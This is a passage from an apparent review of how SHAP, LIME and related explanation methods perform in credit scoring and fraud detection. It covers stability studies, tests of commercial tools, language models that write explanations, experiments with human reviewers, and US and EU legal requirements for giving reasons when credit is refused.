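Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.98. The most important inputs would nearly always head a list of the model's main drivers, but the latest payment ranked in the top four in only 78 of the 100 models.

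The high overall figure is partly due to inputs whose rank could hardly have changed. Only two of the 30,000 accounts were eight months late in April, so the input for that status was bound to rank near the bottom. Lin and Wang warn that inputs in the middle of the ranking moved a lot, and they advise against relying on an unstable input in an explanation to a customer. Their rankings describe the whole portfolio, but one applicant's main reasons may include an input from the middle of the list. The study did not measure how often the main reasons for individual applicants changed.

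### How far SHAP and LIME agree

Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on their combined model, which feeds the predictions of four boosted-tree models and one neural network into a small second network. They ran SHAP on 100 test cases and LIME on 50, and ranked the 17 inputs by average importance. The two top-ten lists shared eight inputs, while two random lists of ten would share about six. The order of the shared inputs agreed only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.43, which could easily be chance). LIME ranked owning a home outright first, but SHAP ranked it eleventh.

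Changing the model affected the top-ten list of inputs less than changing the explanation method did. When Pratama and Tseng applied SHAP to each of the five underlying models, the lists shared 8.6 inputs on average, and the loan's grade and its size relative to income were always in the top three. The neural network and the tree models had apparently learned to give the most weight to similar inputs.

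They were more worried about direction, because the sign of income's SHAP value was the same in only 53% of cases, which they call close to a coin flip. But much of this is expected. Even in a plain scorecard, an input spread evenly around its average gets a positive attribution for about half of the applicants and a negative one for the rest. Signs that differ across applicants therefore don't show that the explanation is unstable. A better test would be to repeat the explanation for the same applicant and see whether the sign changes.

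### Testing commercial tools without a right answer

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports a joint evaluation by Stanford researchers and a non-profit research centre. They used records of about 650,000 people from a US credit bureau to predict serious credit card delinquency within two years. They built a logistic regression and a small neural network, each with 44 inputs, and a boosted tree model and a larger neural network, each with 652. Some participating companies added their own models, mostly tree ensembles.

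Five companies and the researchers applied nine versions of SHAP and LIME to 3,000 applicants whose estimated risk was above 10%, the cut-off for refusal. Each tool had to name four inputs behind each refusal. Since nobody knew the right four, the researchers devised two indirect tests:

- **Matching:** find another applicant with similar values on the four inputs, and check whether the model would accept that person. If the four inputs really explain the refusal, it rarely should.
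- **Changing:** alter the four inputs, in a favourable direction where possible, and check whether the estimated risk falls below the cut-off.

| | SHAP, largest positive values | LIME | Four random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: matched applicants accepted | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: refusals reversed | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: matched applicants accepted | 9% | 18% | 27% |
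| Logistic regression: refusals reversed | 9% | 16% | 2% |

This is the strongest evidence in favour of SHAP in lending. On complex models, the four versions that picked the largest positive values beat random inputs in every comparison. They also beat the inputs most correlated with those they had picked, which is a harder test. The results pool four complex models, so there is no separate figure for the neural network.

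LIME's poor results on complex models may be due less to LIME itself than the table suggests. Two of its three versions ranked inputs by the absolute size of their scores, so they could give an input that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. Two versions of SHAP did the same, and the published averages imply that about 19% of their matched applicants were accepted, compared with 4% for the others. A lender could avoid this mistake without changing its explanation method. On the logistic regression, LIME was better than SHAP at reversing refusals.

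The choices within one method also mattered, though Blattner and Spiess concluded that they mattered less than the choice of tool. That fits the results for the complex models, where the four positive-value versions of SHAP reversed between 13% and 15% of refusals. On the logistic regression, however, the same four versions reversed between 2% and 27%, and the version with the lowest rate did no better than random inputs.

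The two tests have different weaknesses. An input that the model ignores could pass the matching test if it is closely related to one that the model uses, as the late fee was to the missed payment in an earlier example. The changing test would catch this, but it probably favours SHAP, because SHAP calculates its values in a similar way, by replacing an input and recording the change in the output.

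Even the best tool reversed only 15% of refusals on the complex models. Blattner and Spiess point out that each of several hundred inputs has a small effect, so changing four of them can rarely alter an applicant's score much. In a separate task, companies looked for changes that would get an applicant accepted within a year. On complex models, the changes they proposed often failed unless they were unrealistically large or involved many inputs. A tool can thus identify inputs that contributed to a refusal without giving the applicant a way to reverse it.

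### Rare defaults

Most of these datasets contain far more defaults than a typical mortgage portfolio does.

| Study | Model explained | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tejero | Neural network | 0.6% |
| Blattner and Spiess | Logistic regression, neural networks, tree ensembles and others | 15% |
| Pratama and Tseng | Boosted trees and a neural network combined | 22% |
| Lin and Wang | Boosted trees | 22% |

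*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes a stability score for explanations (higher is more stable) and applies it to tree ensembles trained on imbalanced data. On German Credit, LIME's explanations scored 0.79 for a random forest, 0.71 for CatBoost, 0.65 for XGBoost and 0.64 for LightGBM. SHAP scored higher than LIME throughout. Stability therefore depends on the model and the method, but these figures do not isolate the effect of imbalance. Isolating it would require comparing models of the same kind trained on similar borrowers at several default rates.

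The usual remedies for imbalance can also change the explanation. Lin and Wang chose not to add artificial defaulters to their data, partly because doing so might have made the SHAP values less accurate. Tejero gave defaults extra weight in training, which put the network's predictions on a different scale from real default rates.

For example, suppose training counts each default 100 times, and the network fits the reweighted data perfectly. A borrower with a true risk of 0.5% then gets a prediction of 33%, and one with a true risk of 1% gets 50%. If the two borrowers differ only in a missed payment, SHAP on the probability scale attributes 17 percentage points to it, although the true difference is half a point. On the log-odds scale, the difference is 0.70 with or without the extra weight, because the weighting adds the same amount to both borrowers' log-odds. A lender that reweights its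 data should therefore explain log-odds, or correct the probabilities before explaining them.

### What agreement between methods can prove

If SHAP and LIME both rank arrears first, the result is unlikely to be random noise or a quirk of one method, especially when the lists are short and there are many inputs to choose from. But this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods, because the standard versions of both change inputs without regard to the relationships between them. Both can therefore be wrong about a network that behaves strangely on impossible combinations of inputs. In Tejero's study, partial dependence and ALE agreed about loan principal, but it was still unclear why their curves differed from the network's average predictions.

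Blattner and Spiess found that tools with similar results on the matching and changing tests tended to identify similar inputs, whether those results were good or bad. Weak tools were more likely than strong ones to give inconsistent information, but they also tended to fail in the same way. A bank that compared two weak tools could therefore mistake their agreement for accuracy.

Disagreement does not prove error either. The two methods may have compared the borrower with different people, as they may have done for loan status, or picked different inputs from a related group. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a shorter report on the Stanford project, gives the example of separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Once the researchers combined such inputs into one "delinquency" group, the better tools agreed much more often.

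Besides comparing methods, a validator can run the tool on a model whose formula is known, such as a scorecard, where the correct attributions follow from the coefficients. A tool that fails this test is unfit for more complicated models, though passing does not guarantee good results on a network with interactions. A validator can also ask a narrower question, such as what the network would have predicted with arrears set to zero and everything else unchanged. This question has an exact answer that takes one model run to find, whereas there may be no agreed answer to how important arrears were to the score.

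### Turning attributions into sentences

Few applicants can interpret a list of signed decimals, so several groups have asked language models to turn attributions into prose. Pratama and Tseng tested this with Phi-2, a small 2.7-billion-parameter model. They gave it the applicant's details, the estimated risk, the four factors that affected the risk most, with their signs, and general information about which inputs mattered most. They told it to describe how the named factors changed the risk.

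The audited applicant was a 34-year-old renter who earned \$92,000 and had asked to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The estimated probability of default was 94%.

| Input | Attribution | What the text claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting | +0.118 | Raises risk |
| Venture purpose | −0.072 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | Raises risk |

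Three of the four checkable statements gave the wrong direction of effect. The text also left out the loan amount, which was by far the largest driver and an obvious reason to refuse someone who wants to borrow a full year's income. The text was fluent enough that a casual reader could miss these errors.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model relied on general associations about credit instead of the numbers. That could explain what it said about the venture purpose, which sounds risky, but not what it said about income, because associating high income with good credit would have led to the correct statement. One case is also not enough to estimate a failure rate, as they acknowledge, and Phi-2 is far weaker than the models a bank could use today.

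Larger models did much better at a simpler task. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, used 500 LendingClub loans and two credit models, a logistic regression and boosted trees, each with 24 inputs. They gave three language models the correct ranking of the inputs and asked them to return it in a fixed format. The 3,000 answers contained one error, a delinquency count for the "past 2 months" instead of the past two years. The answers contained only ranked names, so the test did not cover mistakes about direction like Phi-2's.

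The language models did much worse when they had to work out the ranking from the applicant's record and the predicted risk. The next table gives the average share of the correct top four inputs that they named. Picking four inputs at random would score 0.17.

| Language model | Logistic regression | With two worked examples | Boosted trees | With two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
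| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Without examples, several of these scores are below chance, probably because the language models named what usually matters in lending, while these credit models relied on other factors. Newer language models may guess better, but one applicant's record is not enough to determine how a credit model weighs its inputs. Geng and colleagues conclude that a language model should only describe a ranking that another method has calculated.

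Pratama and Tseng recommend checking automatically, before anyone sees the text, that every factor it names was among the drivers supplied, that each direction it states matches the sign of the attribution, and that it mentions the largest driver. Any of these three checks would have blocked the text about the venture loan, and the lender could then have used a fixed template instead. But the checks only compare the text with the attributions. A text that correctly reported a negative attribution as "your income lowered your risk" would pass the direction check, yet the applicant might still conclude that earning more would lower the risk further, which the attribution does not show.

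## What happened when people relied on the explanations

Only experiments with people can show how often they misread attributions and whether explanations lead to better decisions.

An explanation can fail in three ways. It may misdescribe the model, as LIME's surrogate does when its predictions are far from the network's. People may misread a correct explanation, for example by assuming that an attribution shows which way the output would move if the input increased. Or they may understand a correct explanation and still make no better decisions, because it tells them nothing useful that they didn't already know. A more accurate method can fix a misdescription and training can reduce misreading, but neither helps an analyst who already knew everything useful in the explanation.

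The most careful experiments come from fraud detection rather than lending. The models in them were mostly tree ensembles, not neural networks.

### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model, a type of random forest, was unsure about all these payments. The analysts first saw only the details of each payment, then the details with the model's score, and finally the details and score with an explanation. Each explanation listed six inputs chosen by SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

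*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts but new payments. This time about 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real work, and analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. The researchers also added two placebo explanations, one listing inputs picked at random and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

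They judged decisions by the share of possible revenue lost. With their estimates of lost sales, lost customers and the cost of fraud, the measure is

$$\text{revenue lost} = \frac{0.8 \times \text{value of blocked legitimate payments} \;+\; 3 \times \text{value of missed fraud}}{4 \times \text{value of all legitimate payments}}$$

Accuracy would have been a poor measure of the analysts' performance. Approving every payment would have been about 85% accurate, better than the analysts did under any condition, but it would have lost more revenue than they did. The loss would have been 13% of possible revenue if all payments were the same size.

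| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per payment, 2021 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per payment, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 60 | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 | 8.9% | 51 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 9.7% | 67 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 11.6% | 58 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 10.0% | 66 |
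| Details, score and random inputs | – | – | 9.0% | 56 |
| Details, score and irrelevant inputs | – | – | 9.7% | 62 |

In the 2021 experiment, seeing the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and adding SHAP explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. The evidence for that recovery is weak, because none of the three explanation methods differed significantly from the score alone, even at the 10% significance level that Jesus and colleagues used.

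The apparent benefit did not recur in 2022. No explanation method significantly changed the revenue lost, and random inputs did about as well as real explanations. Analysts took 16 seconds longer per payment with SHAP than with the score alone. About six of those seconds came from extra referrals to senior colleagues, which the researchers counted as ten minutes each.

In 2022, analysts were most accurate with LIME, at 83.2%, but also lost the most revenue. They blocked fewer legitimate payments than with the score alone, but caught only 39% of the fraud instead of 49%. These differences may be due to chance, but they show how an explanation could look helpful on one measure and harmful on another.

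The explanations did make the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. They also rated the placebo explanations much lower for information quality. They could evidently tell real explanations from placebos, but the real ones did not help them catch more fraud.

The explanations seem to have been reasonable, but they did not improve decisions. Both experiments used a version of SHAP that computes attributions for trees without sampling, so sampling noise cannot account for the results. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts, so they learned little from it. In interviews, the analysts said the explanations helped direct their attention, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted inputs related to past decisions. Neither experiment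 tested whether the analysts understood the attributions, so misreading may also have contributed.

With only three participants, the study could have missed a small benefit, and its results may not apply to other analysts. The order of the conditions could also have affected the results, because the analysts saw the placebos last and may have learned by then to ignore all explanations.

### More confidence, but no more accuracy

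A larger experiment tested whether the version of SHAP matters to the people who use it. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of SHAP with showing no explanation. Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets, including German Credit and a set of home-equity credit lines, and the models were logistic regressions and boosted trees. Each explanation showed the four largest attributions as bars, with short reason codes such as "Age value of 70 is high".

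The next table gives odds ratios for six of the versions. The accuracy and confidence ratios compare each version with no explanation, while the clarity ratios compare it with the average explanation. A ratio above 1 means better odds.

| How SHAP fills in unknown inputs | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the background sample (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| From the background sample, each input separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
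| From similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| With average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| From altered cases with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From cases with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight versions changed accuracy significantly, but several made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. The risk seems to depend on the version, since the increase in confidence with the usual interventional version was small enough to be due to chance.

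The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. For the conditional version, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If reviewers were right 75% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be anywhere from 67% to 81%. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit, but not a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

The version of SHAP that reviewers found clearest draws each unknown input separately, so it creates the least realistic records. Reviewers were confused when SHAP compared a case only with others that had particular model outputs. Comparing a refused applicant with people near the approval line is similar, though it otherwise suits reason codes better. Applicants might react differently from reviewers, but a lender that chooses this comparison should test whether people understand it.

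The researchers also checked whether standard technical measures of explanation quality predicted these reactions. None was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Confidence was lower when explanations concentrated on fewer inputs, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

A lender could test its own explanations with designs from two recent loan-approval experiments. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compares four types of explanation with the model's prediction alone and with no AI, and deliberately includes wrong predictions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants decide on each loan alone and can then change their answer after seeing the AI's advice. Combining the designs would show how often an explanation leads someone to abandon a correct decision.

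### Data scientists who explained away the errors

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than \$50,000. Five used SHAP on boosted trees, and the other six used an additive model and plots of its curves.

The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd. Three noticed that education appeared twice in different forms, which can distort SHAP's ranking, and only one noticed that the data used three names for the same type of employer. Yet participants rated their understanding of the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

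Some participants used the charts to justify results they should have questioned. One concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The two agreed because the model had learned from false ages in the data. SHAP had described the model correctly, and the participant took that as evidence that the model was right.

A follow-up survey asked 197 people with machine-learning experience what the score on a chart for a single prediction meant. 5.6% answered accurately and 16.4% partly accurately. More than half did not understand the score at all, and many of those who got it wrong mistook it for the prediction itself or the person's actual income group.

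About half of the respondents saw incorrect charts, with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These respondents were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready. People with more machine-learning experience and those who read the charts more accurately tended to give lower ratings.

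One reason may be that people are good at inventing stories. A respondent who saw ordinary SHAP charts approved of the model predicting a higher income for widowed people, reasoning that they might have inherited assets. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) argues that an explanation in this form encourages people to supply causes from their own beliefs. A loan officer could do the same with almost any list of plausible credit factors.

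Users of the additive model read its charts more accurately than users of SHAP read theirs and found the task less demanding, although the two models were about equally accurate. The additive model's users were also more sceptical of the model when the charts were wrong.

### A Shapley value near zero in a cancer study

Misreading can also affect decisions outside finance. In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to examine the eligibility rules for lung cancer trials. They imitated completed trials under different sets of rules, using the records of 61,094 patients.

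The eligibility rules are the players in Shapley's game, and the change in the hazard ratio is divided among them. The hazard ratio is the death rate with the treatment divided by the death rate with the alternative, so a lower ratio means the treatment looks more effective. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that a rule's Shapley value is the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that rule, over all combinations of the other rules. Liu's team took a value close to zero to mean that the rule had no effect.

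*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* objects to this reading. An average of zero may hide effects that cancel out, as in the earlier secured-loan example. The same happens in this invented trial with two rules:

| Rules applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Blood-test limit only | 0.85 |
| Age limit only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.75 |

The blood-test limit raises the hazard ratio by 0.05 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.05 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is zero. But dropping it from a trial that keeps the age limit would raise the hazard ratio from 0.75 to 0.80. The Shapley value is correct, but it does not mean that the limit has no effect.

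The study's main conclusion does not depend entirely on that reading. With the relaxed rules, the number of eligible patients more than doubled and the hazard ratio fell by 0.05 on average. This comparison should have revealed any important combined effect of the dropped rules on the estimated benefit. It cannot show that each dropped rule was individually unimportant. Because it uses past records instead of random assignment, other differences between patients could also affect the result.

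The hazard ratio for survival also doesn't measure side effects, which many of the rules exist to prevent. Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021) reports that about as many patients withdrew because of side effects in trials with loose rules as in trials with strict ones.

*Data-driven trial design* applied a similar method to asthma and chronic lung disease. It used Shapley values to choose which rules to keep, then imitated the trials again with only those rules, and the estimated treatment effects changed by less than 10%. A lender can take the same precaution by running the network on the changed record before advising an applicant.

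No one has shown that the lung cancer study's reading of the Shapley values harmed or helped patients. In an interview with Siranosian (2022), *A conversation with James Zou*, one of the study's authors said the findings "may help relax restrictive eligibility criteria".

### Evidence that explanations help

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment by Lundberg and others that gives the most encouraging result on actual decisions. Five anaesthetists reviewed records of past operations and judged whether a patient was at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. But no group saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions could account for the whole improvement.

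Other medical studies mainly asked for opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a model that detects abnormal heart rhythms, and nine said they would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* also liked SHAP, often because it matched their clinical experience, although one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. The fraud analysts' results are a reason to be cautious about these opinions, because the analysts became more confident without making better decisions.

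Explanations may also help people accept a decision that affects them. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a hospital system that showed nurses SHAP explanations of their shifts. Of 156 nurses, 82 looked at the explanations regularly, and those who used them more tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46). But satisfied nurses may simply have been more willing to look, and the researchers did not test whether anyone understood the explanations.

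An applicant who finds a lender's notice convincing may not challenge a refusal that was wrong. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations led people to trust biased models. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that a developer can build a model whose SHAP and LIME explanations hide its use of a protected attribute.

### Penalties and proven harm in lending

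None of these experiments involved applicants who had received a real adverse action notice. The papers do not identify any lender that a regulator has punished because of a SHAP or LIME explanation, or any applicant shown to have been harmed by one. The case study by Shanklin and colleagues is closer to actual practice, but it examines a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons rather than a dispute over a particular notice. Such cases may still exist, because research papers are a poor source of information about enforcement.

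Harm of this kind would also be hard to prove. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an error in the utilisation figure caused the refusal and the notice did not mention it. The applicant would have to show that correcting the figure would have changed the decision. That takes one run of the model as it stood on the day of the refusal, which usually only the lender can do.

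## What the law and supervisors ask of an explanation

A refused applicant can rarely run the lender's model, so what they learn about the decision depends mainly on what the lender has to disclose. US law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. EU law goes further in many cases, giving applicants the right to an account of how the lender used their data and the right to challenge the result. Bank supervisors care more about whether the bank understands its model.

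### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, these must be the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just reply that the applicant scored too low or failed its internal standards.

According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, the lender may not omit a principal one, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying it was too short.

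Because of that last rule, giving "utilisation" as a reason without further explanation can be lawful even when two applicants would need to change it in opposite directions, as in the toy network.

The commentary's examples of how to choose reasons assume a scorecard, where each factor has its own score. The lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average in a comparison group and reports the largest shortfalls. On a scorecard, SHAP does exactly this calculation if its background sample is the comparison group. A network has no separate factor scores, so the lender has to use SHAP attributions instead. The commentary allows other methods that give substantially similar results, but a network has no factor scores from which to calculate the results they should match.

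An invented applicant has an estimated default risk of 35%, and the lender refuses anyone above 15%. As in the example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation raise the network's log-odds of default only when they occur together, in this case by 1.4. The other inputs act independently. The lender runs SHAP against a baseline record that has the best value of every input.

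| Input | SHAP attribution | Estimated risk if only this input had its best value |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.0 | 16.8% |
| Inquiries | +0.9 | 18.2% |
| Loan size relative to income | +0.8 | 19.8% |
| Accounts with a balance | +0.8 | 19.8% |
| Length of credit history | +0.7 | 11.9% |
| Utilisation | +0.7 | 11.9% |

A notice with four reasons would list the first four rows. The network used all four inputs and each raised the estimate, so the ranking helped the lender write an accurate notice. But changing any one of them alone would not have reversed the refusal, while changing either of the two omitted inputs would have. It is debatable whether utilisation was a "principal" reason, because the regulation gives no method for dividing a joint effect among inputs. A lender can find such cases with six extra model runs, one for each figure in the last column.

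The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer-finance regulator, once gave more specific guidance. In a 2022 circular, as the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it, the bureau said that creditors using complex algorithms in any aspect of their credit decisions must still give specific and accurate reasons. It also cautioned that explanation methods applied after training only approximate a model, and that the lender must be able to check the approximation. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on a sample form if that item did not reflect the real reason.

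Neither circular is in effect. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page dates both withdrawals to 12 May 2025 and still listed both circulars in mid-2026. The bureau withdrew 67 documents that day while it reviewed its guidance, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in consumer cases.

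The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. A lender that cannot identify its principal reasons still has the same legal problem, but the CFPB no longer has a current circular with instructions to check what SHAP or LIME produces.

### Supervisors and the limits of explanation tools

Banks also have to manage model risk, the risk of losses from a wrong or misused model. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic (able to act on their own), so it applies to an ordinary credit-scoring network.

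The agencies accept that, for some models, examining the underlying theory may be less practical than other checks, such as "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models. SHAP would count as an interpretability measure, but the agencies set no minimum for its accuracy and no rule for choosing a background sample. The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices.

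The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says the guidance will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The bulletin also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a further framework, for the OCC's own examiners, on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, but the OCC (2026) describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers other systems. A language-model agent that approves loans would therefore fall mainly under the November framework, and a feed-forward scoring network under the April guidance.

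Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks and leaves their legal obligations unchanged. The framework does recognise that an outcome may be harder to explain when a system is opaque.

The campaign group Better Markets thinks this framework is too weak because it does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already guarantees refused applicants a statement of reasons. An audit would add more, because an applicant who receives four plausible reasons cannot tell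 whether they are correct.

Supervisors elsewhere have been more explicit about explanation tools. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, warns that techniques such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate and unstable. It also raises the possibility that banks could use a less explainable model if it performs better and they add safeguards. That may be reasonable for calculating capital, but it is harder to defend for refusing credit to an individual, who is still owed reasons however well the model performs on average.

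### Two judgments from the Court of Justice

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Where it allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. They can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that these rules can apply to credit bureaus, rejecting the argument that bureaus only supply a score and the lender makes the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German bureau. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) summarises the ruling as holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role in granting credit.

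In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer later obtained a score that showed very good credit standing, but could not find out how the company had reached its original assessment because the company invoked trade secrecy.

On 27 February 2025, the Court held that the company had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a form the customer could understand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that this does not mean handing over the algorithm or a formula the customer can't use. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much of it the customer may see.

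The Court also suggested telling people to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, read this as a request for a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the applicant's data that would have led to a different decision. The last column of the table gives such a change for the invented applicant. The SHAP column does not, since an attribution of +0.7 does not show that a lower utilisation figure would have led to approval.

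Bauer and colleagues report a more specific German ruling from 2025, in which the Regional Court of Bayreuth ordered a credit bureau to disclose the weight of each item of data and "what the score would have been without consideration of" it. This also resembles the last column, since it removes one item at a time. Removing utilisation lowers the applicant's log-odds by 1.4, twice its SHAP attribution. The six separate effects add up to 6.3, more than the total gap of 4.9 between the applicant and the best record, because the sum counts the joint effect twice.

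To comply, a bureau that uses a neural network has to choose a value to replace the removed item, which is the same choice of reference that SHAP requires.

SHAP creates its own legal difficulty if its background sample consists of other people's records. Under the GDPR, an organisation that collected personal data for one purpose may not freely reuse it for another, and European regulators treat developing a model and using it as separate activities. Bauer and colleagues call this a "compliance trap", since a lender might break one data protection rule to obey another. They think the recent judgments offer a way out, because courts that order such explanations seem to assume that the necessary calculations are lawful. A lender could also avoid much of the problem by using a single invented reference case, as in the table, but would then lose the comparison with real borrowers.

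### Newer rights under credit and AI law

The GDPR right depends on a decision being fully automated, even after the SCHUFA ruling broadened what counts as a decision. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, the credit assessment need only involve automated processing of personal data. Consumers can then obtain a clear explanation of the assessment from the lender, express their view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. SHAP could help the lender's staff prepare the explanation and decide what to check, but its ranking of inputs cannot replace the human intervention the directive requires.

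Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness but not detecting fraud. A SHAP ranking could help identify the main elements but could not describe the system's role, such as whether a loan officer was free to overrule the score.

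The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and EU lawmakers have since moved towards a start date of 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so the delay may not affect it. Until that is settled, consumers who are refused credit have a firmer basis for asking for an explanation under the credit directive.

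It is uncertain whether current explanation methods satisfy any of these rights. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) presented legal scholars with several kinds of technical explanation and gathered their views through a questionnaire and interviews. The results did not establish that any one of the methods complied with the GDPR. The scholars' views depended largely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

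### An error somewhere nearby

An applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and asks what to change, whereas one who contests it thinks the lender got it wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what an explanation can contribute to such a challenge.

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose probability of repayment is above $\tau$. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability for people with the applicant's true data $x$, and let $\hat p(\tilde x)$ be the model's estimate from the data on file. The lender has wrongly refused the applicant by its own standard if

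$$\hat p(\tilde x) \le \tau \quad \text{but} \quad p(x) > \tau$$

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish this from a stronger claim and two weaker ones:

| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| This applicant would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model did not use |
| This applicant's true data justified approval | Corrected data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somebody similar would get the wrong decision | A counterfactual or an Anchors explanation |
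| The estimate is inaccurate for somebody similar | A LIME explanation |

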